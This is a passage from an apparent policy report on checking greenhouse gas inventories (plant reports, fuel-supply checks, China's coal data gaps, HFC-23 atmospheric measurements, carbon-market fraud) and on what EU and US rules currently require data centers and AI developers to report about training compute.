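Of the 5.60 million tonnes, 4.48 million come from plant reports, and the remaining 1.12 million depend on an assumed emission factor for plants that nobody has measured. A factor of 50,000 tonnes per PJ for this residual would give a total of 5.48 million tonnes, and a factor of 62,000 would give 5.72 million. Real factors for natural gas vary much less. Switching between the two French factors for 2005, 54.7 and 56.7 tonnes per terajoule, would change the total by only 40,000 tonnes, less than 1 per cent.

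For other gases, assuming that the reporting plants represent the rest can make the estimate badly wrong. Large gas turbines burn nearly all their fuel, while small gas engines release some of it unburned as methane. Suppose the reporting plants emit 1 tonne of methane per PJ and the small ones emit 100 (both figures are invented). Applying the reporting plants' average to the whole country gives 100 tonnes. The true total is about twenty times as much, with 80 tonnes from the large plants' 80 PJ and 2,000 from the small plants' 20 PJ. Eggleston and colleagues allow compilers to fill gaps with an average only on the assumption that the reporting plants are representative. A reporting threshold selects plants by size, so that assumption is weakest where size affects how a plant runs. A compute version of the formula might have the same problem with the utilization of small data centers.

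Errors in the national statistics carry over into the residual. If the country really burned 102 PJ instead of 100, the statistics are off by about 2 per cent, but the true residual is 22 PJ instead of 20, which is 10 per cent more. If reporting plants burned 95 PJ, the same error would mean a true residual of 7 PJ instead of 5, which is 40 per cent more. Better coverage therefore makes the total more reliable but the residual less reliable. Studying the small plants, rather than national emissions, requires another source.

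### Negative residuals

The subtraction sometimes gives a negative result. Suppose the plants report 105 PJ of gas in a category for which the national statistics show 100 PJ. The residual is −5 PJ. Gas use can't be negative, so either a boundary or a figure is wrong.

The problem is not visible in the total. At 56,000 tonnes per PJ, the plants report 5.88 million tonnes, the formula subtracts 0.28 million for the negative residual, and the result is 5.60 million, the same as before. To catch the problem, a compiler has to check the residual before converting it to emissions.

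The boundary may be wrong because the list includes plants that belong in another category, which is the most likely explanation for Germany's 126 per cent coverage of gas. A mismatch in units can also push coverage above 100 per cent. The energy content of gas can include the heat in the water vapour that burning produces (the gross basis) or leave it out (the net basis), and for natural gas the gross figure is about a tenth higher. Plants that burned 95 PJ on the net basis would report about 105 PJ on the gross basis. The national statistics may also be too low, as the British figures for petroleum coke were.

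These causes need different corrections. If 15 PJ of the reported gas belongs to factories, the compiler should move those plants out of the category, which leaves a residual of 10 PJ and a total of 5.60 million tonnes. If the statistics missed 10 PJ of gas, national use was 110 PJ and the total should be 6.16 million tonnes. Setting the negative residual to zero gives 5.88 million tonnes, which is right only if the reporting plants burn all the gas in the category and the statistics are too low by the difference. To choose between these totals, the compiler has to find out which plants or figures caused the problem.

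A positive residual may contain the same mistakes. In the first example, 15 of the 80 reported PJ could have come from factory power stations. The small plants would then have burned 35 PJ instead of 20, and nothing in the subtraction would look odd.

### What integration does to the comparison

Once the compiler puts plant reports into the inventory, the two accounts partly agree simply because they share figures. How well comparing them can still reveal errors depends on which figures they share.

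The table applies the formula to four versions of the gas example. In the first, the reports are accurate. In the next two, operators leave 10 PJ out of their reports, and in the last, they report all their fuel but understate its carbon content. All four versions use the reporting plants' average factor for the residual.

| Case | Fuel reported (PJ) | National fuel figure (PJ) | Emissions reported (Mt) | Inventory total (Mt) | Coverage rate |
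|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reports | 80 | 100 | 4.48 | 5.60 | 80% |
| Fuel left out, separate statistics | 70 | 100 | 3.92 | 5.60 | 70% |
| Fuel left out, statistics built from the reports | 70 | 90 | 3.92 | 5.04 | 78% |
| Carbon content understated | 80 | 100 | 4.08 | 5.10 | 80% |

When the statisticians collect their own figures, for instance from the gas network, fuel missing from the plants' reports does not change the total. It is counted in the residual instead. The coverage rate falls from 80 to 70 per cent, which might prompt someone to ask why the small plants appear to have grown suddenly. When the statisticians rely on the plants' reports, the missing gas is left out of both accounts. The inventory is then 0.56 million tonnes too low, and the coverage rate barely changes.

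Understated carbon is even harder to notice. The operators hide 0.40 million tonnes, but the inventory falls by 0.50 million because the compiler also applies their low factor to the plants that don't report. The coverage rate stays at 80 per cent, so comparing verified emissions with the inventory would reveal nothing wrong, even though the national fuel figure is independent. The compiler could catch the error by also multiplying the 100 PJ by the standard factor of 56,100 tonnes per PJ, which gives 5.61 million tonnes. This takes almost no work and is a good reason to keep calculating the old estimate after a better one has replaced it.

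Denmark has gone a long way towards integrating its energy statistics with ETS data, and the two now agree fully. This helps the inventory because no fuel is left unexplained and compilers can use a plant's measured carbon content instead of a national average. Full agreement is much less useful for checking whether the plants report honestly, unless the statisticians got their figures from a source other than the plants.

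The Danish inventory improved more in accuracy than in consistency over time. ETS reports begin in 2005, but an inventory has to go back to 1990. If a country switched to a lower, measured emission factor in 2005, its emissions from gas would appear to fall that year, even if its power stations burned the same gas as before. Eggleston and colleagues leave it to compilers to justify such a break or develop a method that removes it. Plant data may justify the break if the plants changed their fuel or equipment that year. Otherwise, the compiler has to estimate what the plants would have reported in earlier years.

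### Plant reports in the American inventory

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run both kinds of account. Since 2010, its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has collected figures from large sites, generally those that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year. In some industries, including cement and aluminium, every plant has to report whatever its size. EPA checks each report electronically, and the operator must correct anything flagged or explain why it is not an error.

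More than 8,000 facilities and suppliers reported for 2023, covering about 85 to 90 per cent of the country's emissions, according to EPA's *GHGRP and the U.S. Inventory of Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Sinks*. Cars and home boilers emit a great deal and their owners don't report, so the share is this high only because it includes suppliers. A refinery, for example, reports the CO2 from its own chimneys and the CO2 that its customers will release when they burn its petrol. Adding up all the reports would not give a national total, because a gas supplier and a power station may both report the CO2 from the same gas.

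The residual is large in some industries. EPA's *GHG Emissions by Industry*, an older fact sheet, lists landfills, industrial wastewater treatment, glass, zinc, and oil and gas production among the industries with many sites below the threshold. The residual can also grow when plants stop reporting, which they may do after staying below 25,000 tonnes a year for five years, or below 15,000 for three. If a plant that emits 14,000 tonnes a year stops reporting, the reported total falls by 14,000 tonnes even though emissions have not changed.

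EPA's inventory for 1990 to 2022 lists 26 categories in which the agency uses the reports. EPA takes emissions, emission factors or activity data from the reports for its estimates in 22 of these categories, and uses the reports only as a check in the other four.

Adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon, is the simplest case. Its production emits nitrous oxide. All producers must report their emissions, and the inventory uses the reported figures directly. Because coverage is complete, there is no residual, and the formula reduces to the sum of the reports.

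All cement plants must also report, but EPA takes only their activity data and calculates the process emissions itself. The likely reason, based on the fact sheet, is that some plants measure CO2 with instruments in the chimney, which can't separate process emissions from fuel emissions. The inventory requires that separation, so the quantity of product is more useful than an accurate measurement of combined emissions.

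EPA acknowledges the loss of independence only in a footnote. It says that facility reports may not be appropriate for checking an estimate based mainly on them, and that other data may be better suited. Yet in seven of the 26 categories, including cement, underground coal mines and municipal landfills, EPA uses the reports both to make the estimate and to check it. This isn't necessarily circular, since a compiler might take production figures from the reports and compare the resulting estimate with the emissions that plants measured. But the list doesn't show how separate the two uses are.

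EPA's use of facility data created a break in the series, so the agency also recalculated its estimates for the years before each industry started to report (1990 to 2010 or 2011).

### The proposal to end reporting

In September 2025 EPA proposed to abolish most of the program. *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) would permanently end reporting for local gas distribution and for every industry except oil and gas. It would suspend the remaining oil and gas reporting until 2034. In July 2025 Congress had postponed a charge on methane from oil and gas sites until the same year.

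EPA's main argument is legal. The Clean Air Act allows it to demand information to write certain rules, find violations or otherwise carry out the Act, and EPA says it has not used most of the data for any of these purposes. It concedes that this is a new reading of the law. Compiling a national inventory is not among the purposes in the Act, so the data's value to the inventory does little to counter this argument. EPA also estimates that reporting costs companies $303 million a year, or about $37,000 for each of roughly 8,200 reporters.

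EPA adds that other users of the data could turn to more efficient and perhaps more accurate methods, such as voluntary consensus standards. This is unconvincing, because a standard specifies how to measure emissions but gives nobody the power to make operators measure them or hand over the results. EPA also suggests that it could send information requests to particular industries when it needs data. That is more practical, but an inventory needs figures every year, and occasional requests would leave gaps.

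EPA has not yet carried out the plan. In February 2026 it issued a final rule, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026), which only moved the deadline for 2025 data from 31 March to 30 October 2026. EPA had said it would finish its decision on the program by October, according to E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*. Instead, on 8 October, it postponed the deadline again, to 10 March 2027. In a notice (2026), EPA said that it needs more time to consider comments and that companies should be able to benefit from any changes it makes for the 2025 reporting year. Operators are therefore still required to report, but they may never have to submit their 2025 figures.

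The national inventory stopped sooner. According to the consultancy ALL4's *2025 Annual U.S. Greenhouse Gas Inventory*, EPA posted a draft in January 2025 and took comments until March but never published the final version, the first such gap since 1997. The inventory was already complete, and the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group, obtained it through a freedom of information request and put it online. In 2026 EDF said that EPA did not appear to have started that year's inventory.

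The University of Maryland has taken over part of the job. *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States* (Desai, Camobreco and colleagues, 2026) covers 1990 to 2024 and aims for continuity with EPA's series. The university released it on 15 April, the date EPA used to publish its own, as Chemnick (2026) notes in *EPA stopped tracking emissions. So this university stepped in*. The report estimates gross emissions for 2024 at 6,205.3 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, according to Waste Dive, a trade publication. It is not an official American inventory or a submission to the UN, so no government is accountable for the estimate.

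### What an inventory loses without plant reports

If the plant reports stop too, the damage will vary greatly between categories. National totals for CO2 from fuel would be affected least, because they are calculated from energy statistics and emission factors that hardly change. For these emissions, the inventory would mainly lose detail, because EPA has used the facility reports to estimate how much of industry's CO2 comes from refineries, metals or chemicals, which national fuel data do not show.

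Without facility reports, a compiler could probably still estimate cement emissions reasonably well if production figures were available elsewhere, because heating limestone to make a tonne of clinker (the main ingredient of cement) releases nearly the same amount of CO2 at any plant.

Production figures alone would not be enough to estimate emissions from adipic acid plants, because emissions also depend on whether a plant destroys its nitrous oxide before it reaches the air. In a hypothetical example, a plant makes 100,000 tonnes of acid a year and generates 30,000 tonnes of nitrous oxide. Its equipment destroys 95 per cent of the gas, so the plant emits 1,500 tonnes. If production stays the same the next year but the equipment is out of action for one month, the plant emits 2,500 tonnes in that month and 1,375 in the other eleven, or 3,875 in total. A compiler who knew only the production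 figure and the previous year's emission factor would enter 1,500 again. The same error would occur wherever emissions depend on how operators run their equipment, and the inventory would miss improvements as well as failures.

EPA uses the reports only as a check in four categories: lead, industrial landfills, industrial wastewater and substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. The estimates for these categories would stay the same, but EPA would lose a way of finding errors in them, and the published figures would not show the loss.

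Delay alone can cause some of this damage. On the old schedule, an inventory published in April 2027 would cover the years through 2025. Under the original deadline, its compilers would have had the 2025 facility reports for more than a year before publication. If the reports arrived on 10 March 2027, the compilers would have them for only about five weeks.

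## Checks on emissions totals that do not rely on the same reports

Matching installations to inventory categories cannot expose an error that both accounts share. For example, the compiler may have taken an emission factor from plants that understate the carbon in their fuel. Finding such an error requires information that did not come from the installations. Governments and researchers have looked for this information in fuel supply data, statistics from another level of government and atmospheric measurements. In one Chinese case, inspectors obtained it by retesting the coal.

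### Fuel supply

The reference approach estimates a country's CO2 from fuel without any figures on who burned it. An inventory normally uses the sectoral approach, which adds up the fuel burned in power stations, factories, vehicles and homes. The reference approach starts instead from the country's supply of each fuel, known as apparent consumption:

apparent consumption = production + imports − exports − international bunkers − increase in stocks

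National totals leave out international bunkers, the fuel that ships and aircraft load for journeys abroad. An increase in fuel stocks is subtracted because nobody has burned that fuel yet.

A hypothetical country produces 200 PJ of crude oil in a year and imports 900 PJ of crude oil and oil products. It exports 150 PJ, sells 100 PJ as international bunkers and puts 50 PJ into storage:

200 + 900 − 150 − 100 − 50 = 800 PJ

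Some of this oil, say 80 PJ, becomes plastics or road bitumen, so its carbon stays out of the air. At 73,300 tonnes of CO2 per PJ, burning the other 720 PJ emits 52.8 million tonnes. If the sectoral approach counts only 700 PJ of burned oil, its total is 51.3 million tonnes, and the compiler has to find out what happened to the other 20 PJ. A refinery may have left some of its own fuel out of its report, or more oil may have gone into plastics than the compiler assumed.

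The check is useful because pipeline operators, importers and customs offices don't help prepare a power station's emissions report. Even if statisticians relied on plant reports that left out some gas, the pipeline operators' supply figures would still include it.

In practice, the check's independence depends on who compiles the supply figures. The European Union uses energy data from Eurostat, its statistics office, for its reference approach. Eurostat also supports the preparation of the inventory, according to the European Environment Agency's *Annual European Union greenhouse gas inventory 1990-2024 and inventory document 2026* (2026). If statisticians adjust their figures for fuel use until they match supply, the reference and sectoral approaches will also match, whether or not the figures are accurate.

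Each year, the UK compares its supply figures with those its energy statisticians send to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Ricardo's *UK NID 2025* (2025), a set of annexes to the UK inventory, gives these results for 2023 in petajoules. The total includes fuels not shown.

| Fuel | Apparent consumption in the inventory | Apparent consumption in the IEA return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
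| Natural gas | 2,260.8 | 2,252.9 | 7.9 |
| Crude oil | 2,039.6 | 2,039.5 | 0.1 |
| Gas oil and diesel | 372.8 | 358.0 | 14.8 |
| Waste (fossil part) | 78.7 | 62.6 | 16.1 |
| Other bituminous coal | 68.0 | 79.3 | −11.3 |
| Anthracite | 10.8 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| Petrol | −248.0 | −251.6 | 3.6 |
| Total | 4,706.0 | 4,659.6 | 46.4 |

The totals differ by 1.0 per cent, below the 2 per cent at which EU rules call for an explanation. Ricardo attributes the difference to territory (the inventory includes places such as Gibraltar), conversion factors and recent revisions. The anthracite and bituminous coal rows nearly cancel because the IEA return does not separate the two. The petrol figure is negative because the UK exports more petrol than it imports. Only trade and stocks enter the petrol row, since refineries make petrol from crude oil that the formula has already counted.

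A difference of 1 per cent shows that the bookkeeping is consistent, but it is only weak evidence that the figures are accurate. Both totals draw on much the same British energy data, so a cargo that nobody recorded would be missing from both.

Ricardo's annexes also show where British energy statistics have fallen short. Researchers used the position signals that ships broadcast to estimate how much fuel vessels burn around the coast. They put gas oil use by domestic shipping, including fishing and naval vessels, at 1.48 million tonnes, against 0.72 million in the national statistics. The reference approach can also miss shipping emissions, because its formula subtracts any fuel that a supplier records as an international bunker, even if a ship burns it on a domestic voyage.

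The deduction for plastics can hide emissions in a similar way. British chemical works burn gases left over from raw materials that the energy statistics list as non-energy use. The inventory team knows about these emissions largely from the plants' ETS reports. Here the facility reports revealed a gap in the supply-based account, whereas the reference approach is meant to use that account to find gaps in the reports.

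The carbon content of fuel is another weakness. For natural gas, the UK inventory uses emission factors from analyses by the companies that run the gas network, which are independent of the power stations. But for several uses of coal, it uses the average of the factors that operators report under the ETS. A reference calculation that used those factors would repeat any error in them, even if the tonnage of coal were correct.

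### Provincial and national statistics in China

China publishes energy statistics in the same format for the whole country and for each of 30 provinces, so the provincial figures should add up to the national ones. In *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2012) calculated CO2 emissions from both. For 2010, the total was 7,693 million tonnes using the national statistics and 9,084 million using the provincial ones. The difference, 1,391 million tonnes, was about as much as Japan emitted in a year. It was 18 per cent of the national total, up from 5 per cent in 2004.

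Coal accounted for 71 per cent of the gap. National statistics showed raw coal consumption of 3,163 million tonnes, while provincial statistics showed 3,910 million. China's statistics bureau had attributed the mismatch in total energy use to differing conversion factors, but these can't be the whole explanation, because the coal figures differ by 747 million tonnes before they are converted into energy. Coal washing, which removes rock and dirt, and manufacturing each accounted for 37 per cent of the difference in coal consumption.

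One of the two causes Guan and colleagues propose is that small mines and washing plants kept poor records or none. Small firms produced 31 per cent of China's coal in 2009, and some mines that the government had ordered to close had reopened or moved. The provinces' figures for that year show 522 million tonnes more coal consumed than supplied, and unrecorded mines may explain most of that gap.

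The other cause is political. The government judged local officials mainly by economic growth, so they had a reason to overstate output and the energy needed to produce it. The provinces' combined GDP for 2010 was 9 per cent above the national figure, and their combined natural gas production was 28 per cent above it. At the national level, there was pressure to understate coal use, because China had set a target of using energy 20 per cent more efficiently by 2010 and a lower coal figure made that target easier to meet.

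The evidence for local exaggeration is mixed. Provincial totals for cement, pig iron and steel were within about 3 per cent of the national ones, so local officials do not seem to have inflated the figures for all of heavy industry. Guan and colleagues also cite satellite data suggesting that China's official statistics under-reported coal. The true figure for 2010 could therefore lie between the national and provincial totals, or above both if neither included all the small mines.

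Comparing the sum of the provincial statistics with the national statistics revealed a very large mismatch that neither set would have shown alone, but it could not show which set was wrong. It also did not test the emission factors, because Guan and colleagues applied the same ones to both sets. The statistics bureau had revised its national energy data in 2005 and 2010, but neither revision removed the mismatch.

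*Contradictory coal data clouds China's CO2 emissions 'rebound' in 2022* (Myllyvirta 2023), an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief, compares China's official figure for coal demand with the output of the industries that burn most of the coal. Officially, coal demand rose by 3.3 per cent in 2022, but coal-fired power grew by only 0.7 per cent, while steel output fell by 2 per cent and cement output by 11 per cent. The official coal figure implies that China's CO2 emissions rose by 1.3 per cent, while the other data imply that they fell by 1 per cent. Myllyvirta concludes that coal use probably did not grow.

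The same caution would apply to a compute account that added up regional totals. A region might overstate its data center capacity to attract investment, while a national government that had agreed to a limit might prefer a low total.

### Measuring emissions from the air

Emitted gas reaches the atmosphere whether or not anyone reports it. The best-known gap between reported emissions and atmospheric measurements concerns HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, which is a refrigerant and a raw material for non-stick plastics. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 14,700 tonnes of CO2. Factories can capture and destroy the gas, but they have little commercial reason to do so unless someone pays them or a regulator requires it.

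Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, used measurements from five remote stations in Ireland, California, Barbados, American Samoa and Tasmania. Instruments there can take up to 12 calibrated readings a day. Because the stations are far from factories, they measure the background concentration of the gas, which changes slowly. The calculation rests on a simple balance:

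emissions = increase in the amount in the air + amount destroyed in the air

Emissions of HFC-23 in 2023 can be estimated from its concentration in the atmosphere. *Response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025), a report by scientific advisers to the Montreal Protocol (the treaty that protects the ozone layer), gives an average concentration of 36.8 parts per trillion, up 0.97 from the year before. One part per trillion throughout the atmosphere weighs roughly 12,400 tonnes, so the increase was about 12,000 tonnes. The gas lasts about 228 years, so 1/228 of the 456,000 tonnes in the air, or 2,000 tonnes, broke down during the year. Emissions were the sum of the increase and the loss, about 14,000 tonnes.

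Montzka and colleagues estimate 14,200 tonnes, give or take 700. Their model divides the atmosphere into 12 boxes (four bands of latitude at three heights) and accounts for air moving between them. The method also needs a starting assumption about how fast emissions change. Stanley and colleagues assumed no change from year to year, but with a margin wide enough for the measurements to override it.

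To find out where a gas comes from, researchers need stations closer to the sources and data on the wind. At Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, concentrations rise when the wind brings air from industrial areas. A weather model traces where the air had been before it reached the station. Analysts then look for the map of emissions that would best reproduce all the readings. The Met Office's *UK Greenhouse Gas Emission Verification System* describes the same procedure for Britain, where the final step is to add up the mapped emissions within the national borders and compare the total with the inventory.

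Montzka and colleagues calculate that measured and reported emissions of HFC-23 differed by an average of only 700 tonnes a year from 1995 to 2014. For part of that time, rich countries paid factories in developing countries to destroy the gas, under a UN scheme called the Clean Development Mechanism. Measured emissions fell from 13,300 tonnes in 2006 to 9,600 tonnes in 2009, so the method can detect a real cut. The payments had ended by 2014.

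China then reported that it had cut its HFC-23 emissions by 45 per cent in 2015, 93 per cent in 2016 and 98 per cent in 2017. In October 2016 India ordered its producers to burn the gas. Stanley and colleagues estimated that these measures should have reduced global emissions by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017, to 2,400 tonnes. Measured emissions in 2017 were 12,500 tonnes higher than this estimate, and in 2018 emissions reached a record 15,900 tonnes.

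Later work has not closed the gap. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), written by another group of advisers to the treaty, estimates that emissions peaked at about 17,000 tonnes in 2018 and 2019 and were about 14,000 tonnes in each year from 2022 to 2024. For 2024, countries reported 1,003 tonnes from the factories they have to report on, and the panel estimates that other known sources add 500 to 2,500 tonnes. This leaves roughly 10,000 tonnes a year unexplained, with the warming effect of about 147 million tonnes of CO2.

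Part of the excess comes from eastern China. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) uses the Gosan readings to estimate that the region emitted 5,600 tonnes in 2023. China reported about 900 tonnes for the whole country. Montzka and colleagues calculate that this difference makes up about 40 per cent of the global gap.

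The location of most of the remaining emissions is unknown. Adam and colleagues estimate that 8,300 tonnes came from outside eastern Asia in 2023, but the existing stations cannot detect emissions from several important producers. India, for example, reported zero emissions from five factories, and no station is in the right place to test that figure.

Adam and colleagues argue that if HCFC-22 factories are still the main source, they must be destroying less HFC-23 than they report. The size of the gap makes this plausible. Factories generated about 23,800 tonnes of the gas in 2024 and reported emitting 4 per cent of it. If they also emitted the unexplained 10,000 tonnes, they emitted 46 per cent. But Montzka and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from the measurements whether the reports are false or the gas comes from an unknown source. They also think the factories did destroy a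 good deal of HFC-23, because the amount reported as destroyed in 2023 was about twice the gap.

HFC-23 emissions are unusually easy to check because the gas comes from a small number of factories and hardly existed in the air before the 1960s. CO2 emissions are much harder to check because the enormous amounts that plants and soils absorb and release obscure the emissions from fuel. The UK government's annual report, *Verification of UK greenhouse gas emissions using atmospheric observations*, compares the inventory with measurements for all the main greenhouse gases except CO2. Ireland's 2026 inventory includes a similar comparison as an annex, the Irish Environmental Protection Agency's *Comparison of national emissions inventory with inverse estimates from atmospheric observations* (2026).

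Such comparisons can show that reported emissions are too low or too high. Montzka and colleagues give measured HFC-23 emissions of about 150 tonnes a year for seven countries in north-western Europe, including the UK, but those countries together reported 20 tonnes. In Australia, measured emissions were 25 tonnes in 2023, while the government reported 55.

No comparable check exists for AI compute. Computing operations leave no lasting trace that an outsider could collect at a distant station. Electricity use is probably the nearest substitute, but it reveals a data center only to someone who has access to the meter or can see the site.

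### Falsified coal tests in China's carbon market

China's national carbon market began trading in July 2021 and at first covered only power companies. As in the EU, a company that reports lower emissions needs fewer allowances. In March 2022 the environment ministry publicly accused four firms of falsifying emissions data or approving false reports. The firms were consultancies, testing laboratories and verifiers that provided services to the market.

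The main falsehoods concerned coal samples. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's environment ministry slams firms falsifying carbon data*, the ministry charged one firm with making false samples and forging test reports. S&P Global, a financial information company, reported that power companies had sent samples to a laboratory in batches, and that the laboratory had put false dates on monthly tests of the coal's carbon content. The dates made it look as though each month's coal had been tested separately.

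A small change in carbon content can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a power station burns 1 million tonnes of coal that is 60 per cent carbon, and a test report gives 57 per cent:

1,000,000 × (0.60 − 0.57) × 44/12 = 110,000 tonnes of CO2

At an assumed price of 50 yuan a tonne, the false report saves the company 5.5 million yuan. The plant's figures for coal purchases, electricity output and fuel stocks would all be correct, so checking the quantity of fuel would not reveal the false report.

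Some verifiers who should have noticed the problems had done little checking. China Daily (2022) reported the ministry's finding that employees of one company had signed verification reports without taking part in the work. The company had also ignored falsified tests and obvious calculation mistakes. Staff of another firm only "walked around" during a site visit.

The fraud came to light because the government did its own checks. Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation* traces the ministry's closer attention to a case in July 2021, when reports showed that a consultancy had helped companies manipulate their data. From October to December, according to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, the ministry sent out 31 inspection teams, which tested the quality of coal samples as well as checking the paperwork. Testing the coal can expose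 a forged test report even when the report is consistent with every other document in the file.

The penalties later became heavier. In August 2023 China's highest court and top prosecutors issued a joint interpretation of the criminal law, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2023). It allows courts to sentence firms responsible for carbon data fraud under the offence of falsifying documentary evidence. CGTN also reports that the state, provinces and cities all supervise the data. Prosecution makes fraud riskier for a laboratory or a verifier, but it works only if someone outside the arrangement discovers the fraud.

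A verifier paid by the company it checks may lose a client by rejecting a report. Such verification can catch honest mistakes, but it is not an independent check on a company that wants to deceive. Operators in the EU also hire their own accredited verifiers, so the problem extends beyond China. Changing who pays would solve only part of the problem, because a verifier on a fixed government fee could still save time by just walking around a site and signing the form. China's inspectors took and tested their own coal samples, so they did not depend on the power companies for evidence.

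## What data centers, developers and governments report about compute now

Existing rules produce official figures for data centers and developers. The EU collects the electricity use of individual data centers, and its AI law requires developers to calculate how many operations went into their largest models. Figures for whole countries come mostly from researchers, who estimate them from chip sales and the data centers they can identify. The table shows the main sources as of late 2026.

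| Source | Who has to report | Unit | Who receives the figure | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-center database | Sites with at least 500 kW of IT equipment | Kilowatt-hours | The Commission and the site's own government | National and EU totals |
| EU AI Act, documentation | Most providers of general-purpose models | Operations per model | The Commission's AI Office, on request | Nothing |
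| EU AI Act, notification | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Operations per model | The Commission | A list of models |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | None | Nobody | Safety documents |
| Epoch AI's chip estimates | Nobody | Chips and H100-equivalents | – | The estimates |

### Data centers

The nearest equivalent to an installation's ETS report is the annual report that operators of large data centers send to a European database. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to sites whose servers, storage and network equipment have a nominal power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Operators report on the previous calendar year by 15 May, though the first deadline, for 2023 data, was in September 2024.

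This threshold is low enough to cover any site that could train a very large model by itself. If an AI chip and its share of the server draw 1.25 kilowatts, 500 kilowatts is enough for 400 chips. At the speed and utilization used earlier, those chips would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, half the amount at which a developer must notify the EU about a single model.

Each operator reports the site's name, owner, municipality and type, along with 24 indicators, mostly about energy, water and heat. The two most relevant to compute are the site's total energy consumption and the energy that reaches its IT equipment. Dividing the first by the second gives the power usage effectiveness (PUE). A site that takes in 130 gigawatt-hours and delivers 100 to its computers has a PUE of 1.3. These figures don't show what the computers were used for, such as keeping a bank's records or training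 a language model.

The reports include a measure of computing capacity, but it suits ordinary servers better than AI chips. Operators add up their servers' scores on SERT, a standard performance test. If a server has no score of its own, the operator may look one up by the part number of its CPU, the general-purpose processor. In an AI server, nearly all the operations take place on other chips, so two servers with the same CPU could differ enormously in speed. The score also describes the equipment installed on 31 December, while the electricity figure covers the whole year. A site that filled a hall with new machines in December would report their full capacity but at most a month of their electricity use.

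Some operators don't know what is running in their buildings. In a colocation data center, customers install their own machines, and the operator supplies the space, power and cooling. The regulation allows these operators to collect figures from customers through an anonymous internal system, which protects the customers but removes the names that a compute account would need.

The Commission can see every report, and each government can see those from its own territory, but both must keep the figures for individual sites confidential, so the public gets only totals and averages. The public can learn little about AI even from the published size classes, because the largest starts at 10 megawatts and would group a 12-megawatt site with a 500-megawatt one.

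Many reports have been incomplete. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* describes many operators as lacking sufficient or accurate data in the first round of reporting. The Uptime Institute (2025), a data-center advisory company, found that 27 per cent of the reporting sites in the Netherlands, with 48 per cent of the reported floor space, gave neither their total nor their IT energy use. The number of reporting sites was also well below outside counts of Dutch data centers, which range from 184 to 289.

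The Dutch percentages imply that the sites without energy figures were on average two and a half times as large as the others. If the sites that gave figures used 1,000 gigawatt-hours, the estimated total for all reporting sites would be 1,370 gigawatt-hours when scaled up by number of sites and 1,920 when scaled up by floor space. Floor space is probably the better guide, but a hall of AI servers can use many times as much electricity per square metre as a hall of ordinary ones. Neither method accounts for sites that sent no report.

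The second round had different problems, which Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) attributes to operators' worries about confidentiality.

The Commission has since amended the scheme. Its March 2026 draft (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791*, 2026) would have dropped the indicators for data traffic and exempted sites that serve only defence or civil protection. It called for automatic warnings when an operator enters an unlikely figure. It proposed only that a later review consider auditing, which the ETS has had from the start.

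The draft also recommended the reports as a main source for official statistics on data-center electricity, so that operators would not have to report the same data twice. But the reports and the statistics could then no longer be used to check each other, as is the case with Denmark's integrated energy statistics.

The European Commission published the final text of its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) on 21 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council then had two months to examine it before it could enter into force. The first public labels for individual sites should follow in 2027. They will grade how efficiently a site uses energy and water, which has little to do with how much computing it does.

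Commercial directories can't reliably fill the gaps. One of them, Datacentermap, lists almost 2,800 data centers in the EU with an installed capacity of more than 50.5 gigawatts (Eunews, 2026). At full load, that much capacity would use 442 terawatt-hours a year, but all the data centers in the world use only about 415, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The directory's figure must therefore include a lot of capacity that sites don't use, or perhaps haven't built yet.

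The best-known estimate for the United States comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre, which put the electricity use of American data centers in 2023 at 176 terawatt-hours, about 4.4 per cent of the national total. The researchers used shipments to work out how many servers of each kind were in use, then multiplied by the power each kind draws. In inventory terms this is a top-down estimate, and it contains no site reports to compare with a developer's declaration.

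### Developers

Lawmakers set thresholds by the number of operations used to train a model, partly because a developer can estimate that number before training begins. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that an outside party, such as the company renting out the chips, can verify the number without learning the model's proprietary details. It also acknowledges that the number is an imperfect guide to risk.

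Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the provider of a general-purpose model must document the computing resources used to train it. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain what to count. The total includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A provider may calculate it from the hardware, as in the chip-hour example earlier, or from the model's design. The second method relies on a common rule of thumb:

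operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The guidelines accept an estimate that the provider believes to be accurate within 30 per cent, so if a provider reports 2.4 × 10²⁵, the actual count could be between about 1.7 × 10²⁵ and 3.1 × 10²⁵.

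Some training falls outside the rule. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the operations used to train the original. It could use 3 × 10²⁵ operations to modify a model trained with 10²⁶ without having to declare them, although that is three times the notification threshold for a new model.

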